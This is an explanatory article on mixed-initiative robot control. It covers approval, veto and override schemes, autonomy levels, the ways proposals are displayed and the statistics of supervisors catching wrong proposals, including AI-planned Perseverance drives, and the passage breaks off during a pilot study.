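# Mixed-initiative robot control: robots that propose actions and people who approve, delay or override them

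## Robots that propose and people who decide

In mixed-initiative robot control, either the robot or a person may start an action or a change in who is in control. It lies between remote driving, where a person controls every movement with a joystick, and full autonomy, where no person has a say once the robot is running. Engineers use it in drones, search-and-rescue robots, surgical systems, planetary rovers and driverless cars. The robot proposes an action, a plan or an interpretation of the scene. A person, the supervisor, approves or vetoes the proposal, or overrides the robot once it is moving. The supervisor may be beside the robot or in a control room far away.

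An inspection robot might walk the same round through a chemical plant every night, reading the gauges. If a pallet blocks a corridor one night and the robot finds a detour through a storeroom, what it does next depends on how its owners have set it up.

Under approval before action, the robot stops, sends the control room a picture of the pallet blocking its route and a sketch of the detour, and waits for approval. If the supervisor is away at a meal, the gauges go unread. With a veto window, the robot sends the same message with a countdown of perhaps thirty seconds and sets off when it ends unless the supervisor has stopped it. With override, the supervisor intervenes after the robot has set off. For example, the supervisor might notice oil on the floor as the robot crosses the storeroom, press stop and steer it out by hand.

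Suppose the robot's sensors cannot detect the oil. A supervisor who has to approve the detour can prevent a fall if they study the picture before pressing yes, though the robot has to wait briefly. A supervisor with a veto window must study it within thirty seconds. One who relies on override has to notice the trouble while the robot is already in it, then take control of a moving machine in an awkward place. On a night when the floor is dry, the ranking of the three methods reverses, because requiring approval delays the robot whenever the supervisor is slow to answer.

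Programmers of Spot, a four-legged inspection robot, can let it act on its own or have it ask first. Boston Dynamics' *Directed Exploration* describes a feature that lets Spot find its own clear path to a nearby waypoint when something blocks the recorded route. The company's *Mission Service* lists a "Prompt" step, which programmers can add to have Spot ask a supervisor a question, such as whether it is safe to cross the street. The supervisor may be an operator at a screen or another computer program. In DroneDeploy's interface for Spot, the question appears with a set of possible answers, and the user's choice determines what the robot does next.

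### Ten levels and four functions

The standard scale for placing these arrangements comes from undersea work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control the arms and sensors of remote submersibles, and set out ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, a study of air traffic control, give a version of the scale that runs roughly as follows:

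1. The machine offers no help and the person does everything.
2. The machine lays out all the options.
3. It cuts them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object and then acts.
7. It acts, and must then inform the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program settles whether the person hears of it.
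10. It decides and does everything without regard to the person.

Only levels 5 and 6 describe a machine that proposes an action, will carry it out itself, and leaves a person able to prevent it. At levels 2 to 4 the machine advises and the person still has to act, while from level 7 upwards the person learns of an action after the machine has taken it. The proposal, the screen and the supervisor can be identical at levels 5 and 6, but if the supervisor doesn't respond, the machine does nothing at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6. The literature calls level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception.

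Dekker and Woods trace the phrase "management by exception" to factory management, where Frederick Taylor advised in 1911 that a manager should see only condensed reports in which an assistant had already marked the unusually good and bad results. In the mid-1970s, designers of automated plants took up the idea and gave the assistant's job to a computer. Dekker and Woods use "anomaly" for something odd in the process itself, and "exception" for a judgement that whoever is in charge is handling it badly, or soon will be. Sensors can report an anomaly such as the pallet in the corridor. They can't be relied on in the same way for an exception such as a detour across spilled oil, because a robot able to recognise the problem would have had no reason to propose the detour.

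The scale has no separate level for override, because a person who takes the controls halfway through an action moves the whole system from one level to another. Dekker and Woods object that the scale does not explain how people decide when to change levels.

The scale also treats a job as a single decision, and Sheridan himself helped to correct this. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. Two inspection robots that wait for approval are both at level 5, but one may send the supervisor a live picture of the storeroom while the other sends only a line of text saying that the storeroom is clear. The supervisor who gets only the text has to trust the robot's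 analysis when judging its decision. Requiring approval for the decision won't catch a mistake in the analysis unless the supervisor can also check the information behind it.

Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to judge a system first by its effects on people (mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill), and only then by factors such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Researchers dispute whether models of this kind can predict those effects. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, report that such models were of little use in predicting how well people performed, so it is safer to use the levels to describe arrangements than to predict which one will work best.

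### What makes initiative mixed

The term "mixed-initiative" dates from a 1970 teaching program that held a dialogue with its students, and researchers applied it to robots in 1997. Jiang and Arkin, in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, found that most roboticists either left it undefined or borrowed a definition from conversational software. Their own definition requires that the robot and the person each have the authority to step in and take control from the other. That control can range from the robot's steering to the goal of the mission.

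Many systems called mixed-initiative fail this test. Jiang and Arkin sorted sixteen, and in eight of them there was no element of the mission that the robot and the person could each take over from the other. In one rescue system, the robot looked for victims while the operator drove, and neither could do the other's job. MAPGEN, which helped ground staff plan the work of the Mars Exploration Rovers, ran a planning operation only when a user triggered it. In most of the eight systems that passed, the robot and the person shared only the control of motion.

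A strict reading of the test also excludes a robot that can only ask for approval, because such a robot can start an exchange but cannot seize anything. A robot with a veto window comes much closer to passing, since it goes ahead unless somebody objects. The wider sense requires only that either side may start an action or a change of control, so it covers both robots and allows them to be compared.

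The arrangements closest to mixed-initiative control are easiest to tell apart when a pallet blocks the robot's corridor. In teleoperation, the supervisor drives the robot round the pallet with a joystick, and the robot proposes nothing. In plain supervisory control, the supervisor sets the destination and watches while the robot finds its own way there. In shared control, both steer at once. The supervisor pushes the joystick forward, the robot's software steers away from the pallet, and a rule combines the two inputs into one movement. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, treat this combination of inputs as the defining feature of shared control and distinguish it from traded control, in which person and machine take turns. The categories overlap in practice. Jiang and Arkin count a joystick that pushes back against the operator's hand as mixed-initiative, because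 the robot can use it to resist a dangerous command.

It is still unclear whether letting the robot take control as well helps. Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, tested this with a simulated rescue robot that could run either by joystick or by itself. In one group of ten volunteers, only the person could switch between the two modes. In another group of ten, the software could also switch, and it did so when the robot's progress fell too far behind an expert model's prediction. The groups performed equally well at plain navigation, but with groups this small, a modest benefit could easily go undetected. In an earlier simulated experiment by Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), the version in which both could switch gave better results for navigation, a second task and workload, but Chiou and colleagues later acknowledged that practice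 effects might have distorted part of that comparison.

### The supervisor's side

Workload is how much of a person's attention and effort a task takes. The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that people fill in after the task. It has six scales, commonly scored from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how poorly the person thinks they performed. In the full version, the person also picks the scale that mattered more in each of the fifteen possible pairs. A scale's weight is the number of times it was picked, and the overall score is the weighted sum of the six scores divided by fifteen.

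Suppose a supervisor rates mental demand 80, time pressure 70, effort 60, frustration 50, poor performance 40 and physical demand 10, and the pairwise comparisons give weights of 5, 4, 3, 1, 2 and 0 in that order. The weighted score is 990 divided by 15, or 66. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take the plain average, which here is about 52. Scores from two experiments are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same version.

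Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 papers on shared control from 2020 to 2024 and found that NASA-TLX was the most common evaluation tool. Of those papers, 41 had fewer than two participants, and the median among the larger studies was ten, so many published workload scores come from only a few people. A questionnaire given at the end also cannot show when workload rose briefly during an otherwise quiet hour. Some experimenters therefore record how much of the time a person is busy, or add a second task and measure how much performance on it drops. Chiou's volunteers, for example, had to say whether pairs of pictured objects were identical while the robot was under way.

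Situation awareness means knowing what is happening around the robot, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A supervisor may see a forklift on the camera feed without realising that a delivery has started, or may realise this but not expect the forklift in the storeroom a minute later. Dekker and Woods describe newly automated steel plants in the 1970s where supervisors could see little of what the control system was doing and did not know how a manual correction would interact with the automatic one. The supervisors had full authority to step in, but without this knowledge they frequently let faults grow.

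Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. Agreeing with a robot that is usually right is sensible, but failing to check its proposals is a bias that goes unnoticed until the robot is wrong. A system that requires approval before the robot acts is vulnerable to this bias because a supervisor can approve a proposal without looking at it.

### The choices a designer makes

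The designer must decide whether the robot proposes a single movement, a whole route, or only a reading of the scene, such as "this corridor is blocked". The designer must also decide whether the display shows the evidence or just the conclusion, and how long the robot waits for a response. If the robot will act unless the supervisor objects in time, the length of the wait determines whether the supervisor has a real chance to object.

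The default on silence is what the robot does if no answer comes. It can act, hold its position or move to a safe state, though moving to a safe state can carry risks of its own. Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service* describes a feature that sends Spot back when it loses contact with its user and starts another routine if contact has not resumed by the end of the return. The company warns that the robot may travel unexpected distances by itself and endanger people nearby, and it advises owners to set the permitted distance as low as possible. Silence is also ambiguous, because the supervisor may be content, busy or cut off. A robot that treats all silence as consent will act in all three cases.

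The two remaining choices concern people more than software. The first is who can take over, and whether the other side gets any warning. Jiang and Arkin found that control changed hands with no coordination in most of the systems they surveyed, although handovers are a known weak point in teamwork. The second is how many robots one person supervises, since each additional robot leaves the supervisor less attention for careful checks.

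The range of proposals a robot can make has widened since researchers first studied these choices. In *Improved Human-Robot Teaming through Facilitated Initiative*, Few, Bruemmer and Walton (2006) tested a search robot which, in the mode that Jiang and Arkin describe, reported a blocked path and offered to continue left or right. It chose from a fixed set of scripted suggestions, so its operator could learn them all. In late 2026, robots run by general-purpose learned models can follow instructions in ordinary language, recognise objects that no programmer listed and work out how to handle them. In a modest example from Boston Dynamics' *Put It in Context with Visual Foundation Models*, Spot recognises a ladder and changes its planned path to avoid walking underneath. These general-purpose models have no fixed set of suggestions, and a small change in the lighting or in the wording of an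 instruction can produce a different plan. A supervisor who has seen a hundred sound proposals therefore knows less about the next one than the operator of the 2006 robot did.

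## What the robot proposes and how the proposal is shown

When a robot's past record is a poor guide, the supervisor has to judge each proposal on its merits. The difficulty depends on how much the proposal covers and how much of it the display shows.

### Units of proposal

The smallest action a robot can propose is a single movement. Suppose the inspection robot has an arm and proposes to push the pallet aside. The supervisor has to know where the arm will pass and what is near it, which takes seconds if the view is good. In an experiment described below, volunteers at Brown University needed 12 to 19 seconds to decide whether one planned arm movement would hit anything. But a night's round contains hundreds of movements, and a supervisor who approves every one is close to driving the robot by hand.

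When the robot proposes a path, one answer from the supervisor covers more of its movement. To judge the path, the supervisor has to know the state of the floor along its whole length, including stretches that no camera currently shows, and whether anyone is likely to walk across it. These checks can take longer than expected. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes a simulation in which people rerouted one or three drones with varying amounts of automation. They took longer when automation was high, because the routing aid was imperfect and they spent time verifying its work.

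A whole plan puts many tasks in order, and it can be poor even if every step is sound. The inspection robot might propose to visit all the gauges but leave the pump that worries the engineers until last. To notice this, the supervisor needs to know the purpose of the round and what the plan leaves out, and a drawing of the route shows neither. Checking a whole plan also takes minutes rather than seconds. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues describe an earlier study in which six people planned drone missions with a computer's help, and the process could last a quarter of an hour.

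When a robot offers two detours, picking the better one takes less thought than assessing a single detour from scratch, but the supervisor still has to judge whether both are bad or whether the robot has missed a third. A screen that offers only "left" and "right" discourages the supervisor from considering either possibility, so it needs a "neither" button.

A supervisor can answer a question about the scene, such as "Is this the valve?", without knowing how the robot plans. The supervisor needs only a clear view and some familiarity with the plant. MIT Technology Review's *seeing the mind of a robot in augmented reality* reports a test at Brown in which 16 volunteers asked a robot for objects. When a request like "Can I have that bowl?" was ambiguous, the robot asked "This one?" These questions made the job about 25 percent faster and more accurate, but they also led people to think, wrongly,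 that the robot understood phrases such as "to the left of". Even after the supervisor answers, the robot still decides what to do with the information, and it may do something that the supervisor would have refused.

### What a yes covers

A supervisor who approves a plan has not approved every movement that carries it out. The robot works out the details later, using information that neither it nor the supervisor had at the time of approval. If a forklift turns up in the storeroom, for example, the robot may pass closer to the shelves than the plan on the supervisor's screen showed.

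Engineers send the Perseverance rover on Mars a string of waypoints, and its onboard software works out how to get from one to the next. According to *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026), that software has driven most of the rover's journey. So the engineers approve the waypoints, and the rover does most of the steering.

Proposals from robots that run on learned policies leave even more unspecified. A policy is the software that turns camera images into movements, and a learned one may do different things from the same starting point. In *RoboPrompt* (2026), researchers trained three such policies to take bread from a bowl and put it in a pot, a left-hand toaster or a right-hand toaster. Without guidance, the policies spread their attempts over the three targets, so approving "put the bread away" would not have determined where the bread went. Even a preview of the movement is reliable only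 if the robot then carries out the movement it showed, because a policy that recalculates after approval may produce a different one.

Designers can narrow the gap by attaching limits to the approval, such as a zone that the robot may not leave. They can also have the robot check whether events are still going as predicted. *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (2026) describes a system called FFDC that keeps its predicted camera images, compares them with the actual ones, and replans when the two no longer match. In the examples in *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026), such mismatches often coincided with a failed grasp, a blocked motion or a misplaced object. FFDC replans by itself, but a designer could instead have a mismatch cancel the earlier approval and require the robot to ask again.

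### Text, maps and headsets

Text is the simplest display and works over the poorest connection, but it suits some proposals much better than others. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019) point out in *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays* that a robot can easily say "I will rotate the table", but a spoken list of joint angles would be long and almost impossible to picture. *CoRI* (2025) presents software that turns a robot's camera image and planned motion into plain sentences about what the robot intends, how it will move and what the person should do. In a study with 16 people and robots that helped with bathing, shaving and feeding, participants understood the robot's intent better with these sentences than with a fixed script or silence. Understanding the intent is useful, but it is only part of judging whether the movement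 is safe.

A line on a map shows where a robot means to go and whether the route is roundabout, but it shows little about conditions on the way. A camera view might show those conditions, but it lacks the wider setting. Ruff and Calhoun describe one way to combine the two. When people switched between drones, the display pulled back from the first drone's camera to a computer-drawn view from about 12,000 feet, then descended to the second drone. People made better decisions about where to point the new camera than they did when the display cut directly to it, even though they had to wait several seconds for the picture. The results also favoured letting them steer the high view themselves.

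Headsets can draw the proposal over the real scene. The best-known test is *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2017), in which 32 people judged whether fourteen motions of a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. Everyone did the task in three ways. With no preview, they watched the real arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision. At a monitor, they saw the whole motion in advance as a series of blue arms in a 3D scan of the table, and turned the view with mouse and keyboard. With a HoloLens, Microsoft's see-through headset, they saw the blue arms over the real table and could walk round it.

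| Display | Correct judgements | Sensitivity (d′) | Time per motion | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button, no preview | 60% | 0.82 | not comparable | 37 |
| Monitor | 66% | 0.94 | 19 seconds | 42 |
| Headset | 76% | 1.79 | 12 seconds | 35 |

The measure d′ separates skill at telling bad motions from good ones from a general readiness to press stop. It combines the catch rate, which is the share of wrong proposals that the supervisor stops, with the false rejection rate, the share of sound proposals stopped by mistake:

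d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. At the monitor's d′ of 0.94, somebody who favours neither answer would catch 68% of the collisions and wrongly stop 32% of the safe motions. At the headset's d′ of 1.79, they would catch 81% and wrongly stop 19%.

The stop-button condition is a small example of override, and the other two resemble approval before action. The monitor was not significantly better than the stop button on accuracy or d′, so asking people before the arm moved helped little unless they could also see the motion where it would happen. Practice may have slightly improved the results for both previews, because everyone used the stop button first. Even with the headset, people misjudged about a quarter of the motions.

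The 2017 paper reports a 62% time saving for the headset, calculated by dividing the 7.4-second difference by the headset's time. Dividing by the monitor's time gives 38%, the figure in the 2019 version. The experiment is still a standard reference, and *ROS2MR* (2026), which describes a tool for showing planned arm motion in mixed reality, cites it.

Walker, Hedayati, Lee and Szafir tested headset displays for drones in 2018. Wei (2019) summarises their experiment in *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*. Sixty people strung beads for eight minutes at workstations they shared with a drone, and had to step two metres away whenever it came to theirs. Everyone wore a headset, but a fifth of them saw no graphics in it. Three of the four designs made people more efficient: an arrow tracing the drone's path, a floating eye that showed where it was facing, and "NavPoints",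 a chain of lines marked with arrival and waiting times. NavPoints showed the drone's intentions most clearly. The fourth design, a radar-like display of the drone's position relative to the wearer, did not make people more efficient. The participants were working around the drone and had no proposals to approve, but a supervisor also needs to know where a robot is going and when it will get there.

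NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes a phone application that draws a mobile robot's destination, route and safety zone over the camera view. The 58 people who tried it scored 86.5% on questions about what was happening and what would happen next, and more than 96% said it helped them understand the robot's intentions. NYU Tandon doesn't mention a group that judged the same scenes without the graphics, so we can't tell from the score how much the graphics helped.

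Headset previews of learned policies have so far been used mainly for training. *SteerUMI* (2026) shows several motions predicted by the current policy to a person recording demonstrations for it, so that the new examples do not stray too far from what the policy already does. The same display could warn a supervisor that the robot's next move is not settled, for example when the predicted paths fan out in three directions.

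### Simulated runs and predicted video

A simulated run shows what the robot proposes to do before it moves. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes previews in which a transparent robot acts out the next motions. Its arm is blue when the pose is feasible and turns red when the robot can't reach it. The team used a preview in a robotics competition where a fall would have lost them the contest, and credits it with making the robot and operator more reliable together.

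When a plan's outcome depends on chance, a supervisor learns more from many playbacks than from one. Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, built a planner for a simulated rover modelled on VIPER, a NASA rover designed to look for ice near a pole of the Moon. The rover has 24 hours to drill at three sites, survey at least 190 metres of ground and reach an exit. Each drilling takes five and a half hours, which leaves about seven and a half for everything else, and wheel slip or navigation errors can slow the driving. The tool replays a plan many times at different speeds and reports the median completion time, the times of the slow runs and the share of runs that succeed. If half the runs finished within 22 hours but the slowest tenth took more than 25, a playback of a typical run would show the rover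 finishing with time to spare, even though the plan fails at least one time in ten.

Running a simulation more times will not reveal a hazard that the simulator leaves out. If the storeroom floor is wet but the simulator models it as dry, the simulated robot crosses safely in every run.

Learned models can now produce a preview without a hand-built simulator. A video world model takes a picture of the scene and either an instruction or the robot's intended actions, then generates a video of what would follow. *Learning Primitive Embodied World Models* (2025) suggests, as a possible application that was not tested, that an operator could watch such a video and correct the plan before the robot acts. In some systems the video is the plan. *From Video to Control* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that people can inspect these plans in advance, but that separate software then has to turn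 the frames into movements. The supervisor doesn't see that step, so the robot can still move badly when the video looks right.

The films often wrongly show success, which is a serious problem when people use them to decide whether to approve an action. *RoboTrustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven video models on pictures of real robot workspaces with instructions, some of which were impossible to carry out. Three people rated each of 1,260 videos. When told to move a white cup that was not there, two models added one to the video. Kling-v2.6, the strongest model overall, scored 0.84 out of 1 for completing feasible tasks and 0.73 for completing impossible ones. Its picture quality was almost the same in both cases (0.83 and 0.82), so viewers could not rely on sharpness to spot an impossible task. Its realism fell from 0.61 to 0.37, which suggests that people can spot some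 of the false videos if they look carefully and compare them with the original picture. GPT-5.4, a language model that can read images, ranked the models similarly but scored the videos more leniently than the human raters, particularly on physical detail.

These seven models worked from instructions, but a preview of a proposal would more naturally work from the robot's intended movements. Models that do this get better results, though they show the same bias. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that earlier models turned failed grasps into completed ones, and that its own method cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the success rates a language model estimated from generated videos had a correlation of 0.983 with the real rates across six policies.

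A correlation like that helps an engineer choose between policies, but is much less useful to a supervisor judging the next movement. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes agreement on policies from agreement on single attempts. Suppose a robot succeeds in 70 attempts out of 100, and the video model also shows 70 successes. If the model's predictions are unrelated to which attempts will fail, it will show success in about 21 of the 30 that do, and a supervisor who approves whatever looks good will approve all 21. Before anyone relies on predicted video for approval, the model's makers need to publish how often it shows failure for attempts that do fail.

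### Reasons and confidence

A robot can show a proposed path on a map with or without its reasons for choosing that path, and with or without an indication of its confidence. Designers should treat these choices as separate from the form of display, because reasons have their own effect on people.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested how much a software agent should reveal to somebody directing several unmanned vehicles. The agent recommended two plans for each mission, a first choice and a fallback. In three of every eight missions, its first choice was wrong given outside information, such as the commander's intentions. The display showed the basic plan alone, the plan with the agent's reasoning, or the plan and reasoning with projected outcomes and their uncertainty. People made better decisions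 when the display revealed more, and their workload and response time did not increase. They also trusted the agent more, with no visible harm. Always accepting the first choice would have been right in only five of every eight missions, so the better scores came from telling good advice from bad.

Later tests with software advisers were less encouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the joint result. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found that explanations made people less likely to accept wrong advice about mazes when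 the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made the answer easy to check.

That finding probably explains much of the difference between the earlier results. It also gives robot designers a usable rule, which is to explain a proposal by pointing to evidence the supervisor can check. A supervisor can check "I chose the storeroom because this picture, taken a minute ago, shows a clear floor", but can only believe or disbelieve "I chose the storeroom because it is the safest route". The rule only helps if supervisors look at the evidence. In *Foresee* (2026), some of the 24 people who followed generated previews while doing manual tasks overlooked the explanations they were offered.

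A language model's explanations can also misrepresent the plan. Ho and colleagues added an assistant that answers scientists' questions about the lunar rover's route in their own vocabulary. It must base each factual claim on the question or on the output of a tool, such as a fresh run of the planner. With these restrictions, 90.9% of its answers were faithful to what the planner had produced, far more than when the same model had no tools. About one answer in eleven was still unfaithful, and even a faithful answer can describe a bad plan.

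### Proposals the supervisor can edit

A supervisor who can only approve or reject a proposal has an awkward choice when it is nearly right. The simplest improvement is to let them ask for another. In the 2019 version of Rosen and colleagues' headset system, the user sets a target position for the robot's hand, views the planned motion, and either approves it or has the software plan again. The user cannot tell the software what was wrong with the first plan, so the second may have the same fault.

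*RoboPrompt* allows a more direct correction. While the policy is running, a person gives it a push in some direction, and the policy works the hint into its own motion. On all three policies tested, the movement followed the person's direction in more than 95% of interventions. Because the person may choose a poor direction, an edited proposal needs checking as much as the original did.

Clare and colleagues let people change the planner's goals. In their experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in 2012, 30 volunteers each supervised two simulated aircraft, a simulated boat and a simulated armed drone in two 20-minute missions. They searched an area for targets, tracked them and approved any weapon launch. Whenever the planner found a schedule at least 5% better than the current one, a button flashed green and a sound played. Volunteers could accept, reject or modify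 the new schedule. They could also drag a neglected task into the plan to see which other tasks it would displace.

The planner scored schedules on five aims: covering new ground, carrying out the searches the volunteer had asked for, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. One group worked with a fixed scoring rule, another could choose one aim as the priority, and a third could tick any number of aims. A ticked aim had a weight of 1 and an unticked aim had a weight of 0.05, except that destroying targets had a weight of 0 when unticked, so that the planner could never schedule an attack nobody had asked for.

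Suppose schedule A scores 0.8 for coverage and 0.2 for tracking, schedule B scores the reverse, and the two score equally on the other aims. If the volunteer ticks only coverage, A totals 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.81 and B totals 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.24. If they tick only tracking, the totals swap, so the planner recommends B instead of A and the volunteer knows why.

The group that could tick several aims rated their own performance and confidence highest. They also had more attention to spare and did better than the fixed-rule group on a test of situation awareness that involved relabelling targets when new intelligence arrived. But the groups did not differ significantly in ground covered, targets found and tracked, or hostile targets destroyed. The case for editing in this experiment is therefore that it kept people better informed, which might help when the planner is badly wrong, a situation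 that did not arise in these missions.

The earlier six-person study shows why a mission performance score may miss part of the benefit. Its volunteers were told to maximise the value of targets and minimise time. By those two measures, the best plans came from a version that did not let them adjust the planner's aims, but they preferred and trusted the adjustable version. They later explained that they had also been weighing risk, which the score did not include.

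### The Perseverance drives of December 2025

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres on Mars along routes that Anthropic's AI model Claude had planned for engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. NASA calls these the first AI-planned drives on another world. Human planners had done this work for 28 years, because signals take about twenty minutes to arrive, which is too long for steering by joystick. Nobody on Earth could have overridden the rover in time to prevent an accident, so safety depended almost entirely on checking the routes before sending them.

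The model proposed a continuous path with waypoints. The engineers had given it data and experience from years of driving the rover. It used orbital images and slope data to identify features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then plotted the route between them. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the model built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language.

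The engineers then ran the commands through a digital twin, a software replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 variables. NASA says this was to make sure the instructions were compatible with the rover's flight software. According to Anthropic, the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

People also reviewed the plan, but NASA's account of the drives leaves out what they changed. Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, says that only minor changes were needed and describes one of them. Ground-level images, which the model had not seen, showed more clearly the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, and the rover's drivers split the route there into shorter segments than the model had. Sand can trap a rover permanently, as it did an earlier Mars rover, Spirit, in 2009.

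The drivers improved the plan because they had evidence that the model lacked. If they had worked only from the orbital pictures, they might well have drawn the same route and approved it with confidence. A simulation loaded with the same overhead data could not have helped them. This suggests giving the supervisor of an ordinary robot at least one source of information that did not go into the proposal, such as a second camera or a recent report from someone on site.

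NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* lays the planned route for 10 December over the one the rover took. The two lines are close but not identical. The mission's human drivers set the opening stretch using pictures the rover had taken of the ground ahead. For the rest, engineers approved waypoints and boundaries, and the rover's self-driving software could choose its own path only inside "keep-in zones", which the map marks with green boxes.

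Two successful drives give little evidence of how often such plans would go wrong, and the halving of planning time that Anthropic reports is the engineers' estimate. People do give some attention to what happens between waypoints, but only after the drive. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows a tool that replays the drive with the paths the rover considered, so that its drivers can see why it chose one over the others.

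## Approval before the robot acts

The Perseverance drivers had enough time and evidence to judge the model's routes properly. Most people who supervise robots respond with much the same button but have less evidence to base their decision on.

### What makes a yes count

Requiring approval before a robot acts protects people only if the supervisor's answer depends on what the robot proposes. If the supervisor would approve a bad detour as readily as a good one, the approval step delays the robot without making it safer.

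A supervisor has really approved a robot's proposal only if they understand it, can foresee its effects, have time to judge it, and can refuse it without penalty. Similar conditions are supposed to be met before a patient agrees to an operation, and Olson and Sarter (1999) applied the medical term "informed consent" to airline cockpits in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*.

A supervisor can understand a proposal without foreseeing its effects. The supervisor of the inspection robot may understand "detour through the storeroom" but not know that, after any detour, the robot restarts its round from the first gauge. Supervisors can also be short of time when the screen shows no countdown, because a phone is ringing or two other robots are waiting. The penalty for refusing may be a form to fill in, or a manager who counts missed gauges but not risky detours.

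A supervisor can also have the authority to refuse a proposal but be unable to judge when to use it. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, Olson (2001) argues that a decision aid takes authority away from pilots when its reasoning is too complex for them to assess. He cites a study of a flight-planning aid that ignored where a storm was heading. Pilots often followed its risky suggestions, though they were free to reject them.

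Good conditions make a right answer more likely but can't guarantee one. For example, a remote worker wrongly answered a query from a driverless Waymo car.

### Twenty wrong proposals in a thousand

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 proposals and 20 of them are wrong. The table compares a careful supervisor with a careless one. Both have a false rejection rate of 3%, so each rejects about 29 of the 980 correct proposals.

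| | Catch rate 90% | Catch rate 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals stopped | 18 | 3 |
| Wrong proposals carried out | 2 | 17 |
| Sound proposals stopped | 29 | 29 |
| Share of refusals that were right | 38% | 9% |

Even the careful supervisor refuses more sound proposals than unsound ones, because sound proposals are so much more common. Colleagues who look only at the refusals might conclude that this supervisor is fussy.

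Whether approval is worth its cost depends on what the mistakes cost. Let p be the share of proposals that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false rejection rate. Let H be the harm from carrying out a wrong proposal, D the cost of stopping a sound one and k the cost of making one check. Approval then pays for itself, compared with letting the robot act unchecked, when

p × c × H > (1 − p) × f × D + k

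If a check takes half a minute and a wrongly refused detour wastes ten, the right-hand side, which is the time lost to checks and wrong refusals, is about 0.8 minutes per proposal. The careful supervisor's checks are worthwhile if the average wrong proposal would do damage equivalent to more than 44 minutes of lost time. For the careless supervisor, the threshold is nearly four and a half hours. A fall that wrecks the robot exceeds both thresholds, so even a poor check can be worthwhile, although 17 of the 20 wrong proposals still go ahead.

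Supervisors tend to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, even when their skill stays the same. The headset users at Brown had a sensitivity (d′) of 1.79. If 20 of 1,000 proposals were bad, a supervisor with that sensitivity and no bias toward approving or refusing would catch 16 of them but also stop more than 180 sound proposals. Few workplaces would accept that, so the supervisor starts to demand stronger evidence before refusing.

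Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that d′ comes from, gives the best threshold. The supervisor should refuse when the evidence is at least β times likelier to come from a bad proposal than from a good one, where

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (D / H)

catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − ln β / d′)

and Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a proportion. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, β is 49 and the best catch rate is only 10%. If passing a wrong proposal costs ten times as much as stopping a sound one, β falls to 4.9 and the catch rate rises to 50%, with about 4% of sound proposals stopped. A supervisor who hears complaints about delays and never about near misses will behave as though the two costs were equal.

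That calculation assumes that the supervisor studies every proposal, but the rarity of wrong proposals also makes this less likely. If one proposal in fifty is wrong, the supervisor checks 49 sound ones for each wrong one. Many mistaken approvals also do no visible harm, so the supervisor doesn't learn of them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) measured the combined effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Their volunteers missed about 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

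### Thirty pilots, eight descents

Training and experience don't remove the problem. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents each while responding to instructions from air traffic control (clearances). The automation proposed goals and actions for carrying out the clearances, and the pilots could reject these proposals. Each descent contained a different planted conflict.

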